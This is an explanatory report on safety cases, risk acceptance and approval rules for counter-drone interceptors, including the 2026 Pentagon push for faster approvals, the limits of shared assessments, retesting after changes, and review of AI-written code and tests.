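Testing cannot remove all the risk, so someone has to accept what is left. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official with the right authority must accept it before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. Under US acquisition rules, a service's top acquisition official accepts High risks, a program executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the program manager accepts the rest. Representatives of the users must also formally agree to High and Serious risks.

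The test centre's rule on human error would keep the risk of shooting down an airliner at High if the main safeguard were an operator's approval. Neither the program manager nor the base commander could then accept that risk. This is sensible, because both are under pressure to get the system working.

Airline passengers bear some of the risk too, although they have no say in the decision. The example base should therefore get written agreement from the airport and the civil aviation regulator, and give them the same evidence it gives the military official.

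American bases also need legal authority. U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* lets the defense secretary authorise action against drones that threaten "covered" sites. To get approval, a base submits forms showing that it has completed its tests, consulted outside agencies and obtained safety and legal assessments. These forms show that people did the required work, but a safety case must also explain why the results are good enough. The opinion article *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?* (Khan, 2026) warns that organisations can finish the paperwork and declare the problem addressed without having much real capability.

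The safety case should begin by stating exactly what the official is approving. For the example base, the statement might be "The interceptors are acceptably safe against drones flying at up to 250 km/h, in visibility above 3 km, while an airspace coordinator is on duty." The table outlines the main supporting claims, with invented results.

| Claim | Evidence | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
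| The interceptor starts turning away within 3 s of an abort | 600 aborts on the bench and 40 in flight, with the slowest at 2.7 s | Yes, up to the network load tested |
| The interceptor stays out of the approach path | A full check of the monitor's code, and 60 flights at the boundary with at least 35 m to spare | Yes, up to the wind speeds tested |
| The image model labels crewed aircraft as drones in fewer than 1% of approaches | 300 approaches by a separate team, without a mistake | Yes, in visibility above 3 km |
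| The operator has at least 12 s to decide | 200 replayed approaches, with all the information on screen within 21 s | Yes, up to 250 km/h |
| In veto mode, operators stop any engagement of a friendly aircraft during a raid | 30 mock raids, in which operators stopped it every time | No |

The operators succeeded in all thirty mock raids in veto mode, but they knew that every raid included one friendly aircraft, which they would have no reason to expect in a real raid. Even without this problem, thirty successes would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. The official should approve the system for use in approval mode and keep veto mode locked. The trainers could then run more raids, some with no friendly aircraft and some with two, without telling the operators how many to expect.

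The safety case should also include evidence against its claims, such as the model's trouble with gulls at dusk, and a list of tests that nobody has done. The approval needs an expiry date and conditions that would end it early, such as a visibility sensor failure or a new approach route at the airport.

### The Pentagon's push for faster approval

On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, signed a memorandum on speeding up the use of counter-drone equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must treat delays in handling requests as an operational risk. Task Force 401 will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all counter-drone weapon reviews.

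The department's summary, *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), adds these rules:

- If a weapon has already had a safety review, the service doesn't review it again for the same configuration and use, except after a material change that adds a new risk.
- Officials can grant interim or conditional approval if tests support a low or manageable risk.
- Anyone who denies a request must record the reason and send it to the task force.
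- If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the defense secretary's office.
- Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.

The memorandum also orders a single process for granting an "authority to operate", to cut the wait from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed their tests. This authorisation mainly concerns whether software is secure enough to run on a military network, so it provides little evidence about whether an abort order will reach an interceptor in time.

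A corrected version followed on 5 November and, according to Vincent, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The reported corrections concern lawyers. Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser, and a line about who would help to coordinate a "fielding review" is gone. Vincent describes no change to safety tests or to the rule on repeated safety reviews.

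The memorandum doesn't authorise anyone to compromise public safety or change the existing rules on using the equipment. Its effect will therefore depend on how officials interpret "configuration" and "material change".

### The case for speed

Slow approval can leave people undefended. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (January 2026) drew on visits to 10 sites where drones had intruded and interviews with officials from 35 organisations. The inspectors found over 20 policies and related documents, some of which contradicted one another. A large percentage of installations had no approval to use counter-drone equipment, and the Pentagon and the military services kept different lists of which sites qualified.

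A 2020 policy required a base to buy the equipment and test it in an operational setting before applying for approval. Testing first is good for safety, but few commanders will want to pay for the equipment and tests without knowing whether they will get approval. Even without it, every base still had the right to defend itself against a hostile act.

The advisory is stronger evidence for clearer rules than for shorter safety reviews. The Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery* reports that the task force then clarified the policy for commanders, and that the inspector general closed the recommendation in February. That was seven months before the memorandum, so some of the delays the inspectors found may already have ended.

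In March, after a drone attack killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, DefenseScoop quoted Brigadier General Matt Ross, director of the counter-drone task force JIATF 401, as saying that the war with Iran had "elevated the sense of urgency". Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles* reports that the task force has since published a handbook that draws on lessons from the war. The Kuwait attack does not show whether faster approval would have prevented the deaths.

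The evidence from American airports is less clear. Khan writes that the FAA recorded 601 drone sightings near airports between April and June 2026, up from 320 in the previous quarter. Better flying weather may explain part of the rise, and some sightings are mistakes. In Khan's example, a pilot reported a possible collision near New York's JFK airport, but inspectors found no evidence of one.

The amount of work is also a reason to share assessments. An FAA official told Reuters that the agency had approved over 1,000 coordinations with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security on counter-drone deployments (Shepardson (2026), in *US vows to speed up deployment of counter-drone systems to address threats*). If reviewers don't have to recheck the same battery, they can spend longer on sites that need closer review, such as a base beside an airport.

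A rough calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a two-month review at the example base has a 1% chance of finding a serious hazard that would otherwise have a 1% chance of bringing down an airliner with 150 people on board. On average, the review saves 0.01 × 0.01 × 150 = 0.015 lives. Suppose also that an attack on the undefended base would kill three people, and that the interceptors would stop 70% of attacks. The delay then costs:

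Expected deaths = 2 months × monthly chance of an attack × 3 × 0.7

The expected harm from waiting for the review equals the expected harm the review prevents if the chance of an attack is about 1 in 280 a month. A base in a quiet country probably faces a lower chance, so it should finish the review. A base under regular attack should start using the interceptors sooner, especially if the airport has already stopped its flights. All the inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why one deadline doesn't suit every base.

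### What a shared assessment can miss

Suppose another base has used the same interceptor safely for a year. Its network delivers every order within one second, so the interceptor has never discarded an abort. The shared assessment correctly records that aborts work. The example base then buys the same interceptor, with the same software, to use against the same drones. Its network can take up to three seconds to deliver an order, and on a busy night the interceptor discards an abort that arrives too late.

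Whether the memorandum's rule would prevent this depends on what "configuration" means. If it includes the command system and network, the two bases have different configurations and the second needs a review. If it means only the interceptor, the reviewers can skip the one test that would have found the problem. The exception for material changes doesn't fully solve this, because someone has to look for new risks before deciding whether a change has created any.

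| Evidence the example base can reuse | Evidence it has to produce itself |
|---|---|
| Battery and motor failures | Network delays and abort times |
| Checks of the monitor's code | The monitor's map and boundaries |
| The image model's results in similar conditions | False alarms from local birds and traffic |
| Where debris falls relative to the interception | How many people are underneath |

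Existing practice separates general performance from local conditions. A Sandia National Laboratories (2019) briefing on counter-drone testing lists baseline performance, degraded performance and site surveys separately. A newer Pentagon policy gives commanders 60 days to issue procedures for their own installations, according to the U.S. Department of War. Local procedures matter most near cities and airports, where civilian safety is a concern (DefenseScoop, 2026). But a base can write these procedures without measuring anything, so they don't replace local tests.

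The November agreement among five departments includes an evaluation before deployment, according to Singsit (2026) in *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*. This evaluation may provide another check, but it would need to cover each site to detect a slow network.

The task force could find out how much shared assessments miss by giving 20 varied sites the shared assessment and then a full local review. Reviewers would count the serious hazards that only the local review found. If they found none at any site, the results would support a miss rate below about 14% of sites. If they found such hazards at five sites, the task force would have strong evidence against relying on shared assessments alone.

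The task force should also measure how much of each approval is spent on testing and how much on waiting. If an approval takes 120 days, with 15 spent on tests and 105 waiting for signatures, the Pentagon could cut most of the delay without dropping a test. If the tests take 100 days, it faces a harder choice between speed and testing. The "risk of inaction" records could supply this evidence if each entry included the cause of the delay and anything reviewers found in the meantime. They would then also show which delays were useful, such as a nine-day delay in which reviewers found that aborts can fail.

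Until someone collects such evidence, the example base should reuse the general results and repeat the local tests. The bench tests with a busy network take days rather than months. Silent running takes longer, but an interim approval could let the base use its interceptors in approval mode if it is attacked before it has collected the rest of the data.

### Which changes reopen which tests

An approval applies to one combination of equipment, software, settings and procedures. The base needs a rule for each kind of change, or its staff will have to argue about every update.

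| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained image model | The separate team's image tests from the start, then silent running and some live interceptions |
| Firing threshold outside its approved range | Replays of recorded tracks, silent running and the hazard analysis |
| New radio or network equipment | Delay and abort tests on real hardware with a busy network |
| Command-system update | All eight interface checks, restart tests and silent running |
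| New operator procedure or fewer staff | Mock raids |
| New airport route | Boundary checks in the command system and monitor, and the casualty estimate |
| Faster drones | The time budget, then hardware tests at the new speed |

A new airport route or a faster drone can make the system unsafe even if nobody at the base has changed anything. The base should therefore review the safety case every few months as well as after each update.

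The size of a change is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. Engineers could fix the lost abort by changing one number, so that the interceptor accepts orders up to four seconds old instead of two. But the same limit applies to launch orders and target updates. A drone flying at 150 m/s covers 600 m in four seconds, so the interceptor could act on a badly outdated position. A better fix would keep the two-second limit for launches and updates, and accept an abort of any age if it applies to the current engagement. Either way, engineers have to repeat the launch tests as well as the abort tests.

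Before switching to a new version, the base can run it alongside the approved one for two weeks. Both receive the same tracks, but only the approved version can send commands to the launchers. Engineers then examine every track the two versions treat differently and need to explain each difference, including those where the new version seems to have done better.

Some changes can't wait that long. At Dhahran, restarting the Patriot would have removed the clock error while the crew waited for new software. The example base could restrict a faulty system at once by locking veto mode or closing off part of its engagement area. Adding a restriction is usually safe for other aircraft, but it can let an attack through, so the commander still has to agree, and removing one should always require tests.

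### Going back to an earlier version

The base should store the last approved combination as a complete set. Suppose an update changes the command system, image model, monitor's map and firing thresholds. There are 16 possible combinations of old and new versions, and the engineers have tested only two. If they restore only the old image model after a problem, they create a combination that nobody has tested.

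Engineers also have to practise returning to the old version on the test bench, because the new command system may have saved its flight plans in a format that the old one can't read. They should time the procedure and decide how to protect the base while it is under way. At the live site, the crew should disconnect the launchers before starting, and reconnect them only after the command system has confirmed every version and setting.

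The conditions for returning to the previous version should be in writing before an update is installed. The example base might go back if the system even once recommends engaging a known civil flight or orders a launch without authorisation, or if false alarms double over a week. An operator should be able to go back without first persuading the company that wrote the update. However, the old version isn't always safer. If the update corrected a fault that could misdirect an interceptor, the base might have to stop using the interceptors until a third version is ready.

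### AI-written code

Some updates will contain AI-generated code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a Pentagon instruction on such code that came into force on 8 September 2026. The instruction encourages using AI to develop software but treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". The code must go through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. The developers remain fully accountable for the result.

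At the example base, this would cover an AI-written program that translates messages between the command system and the interceptor. Human approval is a useful safeguard, but a reviewer could read every line of that program and still miss the lost abort, because a two-second limit looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know that the network can take three seconds. The change therefore needs the same hardware tests whether a person or an AI wrote it.

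Tests that AI writes can have a similar weakness. Suppose a specification measures an order's age from when the operator sends it, but a model misreads this and measures from when the interceptor receives it. If the same model writes both the program and its tests, the tests may contain the same mistake and the program will pass. A separate team should write the tests for aborts and authorisations from the original requirements.

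The instruction also requires developers to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records would help the base find related code if one model turned out to make a particular mistake. Another rule requires continuous monitoring of AI performance in use. For the interceptor, this could mean comparing the weekly false-alarm rate with the rate during silent running.

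AI may also produce updates faster than the base can test them. If a supplier sends ten updates a week and silent running takes two weeks, the base should combine them into one tested release every month or two. The base can handle an urgent safety fix separately.

### What to log and report

Whenever the system starts, the command system should compare every version and setting with the approved list. If any differ, it should lock the launchers and show the operator which ones. The log should keep this result with each engagement, because investigators can't reproduce a failure without knowing which software was running.

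For each engagement, the log also needs:

- every track and message, with the time at both ends
- what the operator's screen showed, and when
- the software's recommendation and the operator's decision
- any action by the monitor
- where the target and interceptor came down

The base should log cancelled engagements and near misses in the same detail. An operator who stops a launch at a light aircraft has caught a mistake that the other safeguards missed, but there may be no formal investigation because nobody was hurt. The operator should be able to report the incident without fear of punishment.

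Within a day of finding a serious fault, the example base should report it to the manufacturers, the airport and other sites with the same software, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. American bases could also add these reports to the task force's store of hazard assessments. If the example base reported its lost abort there, other bases with slow networks could check their own time limits before they needed to call off an interceptor.
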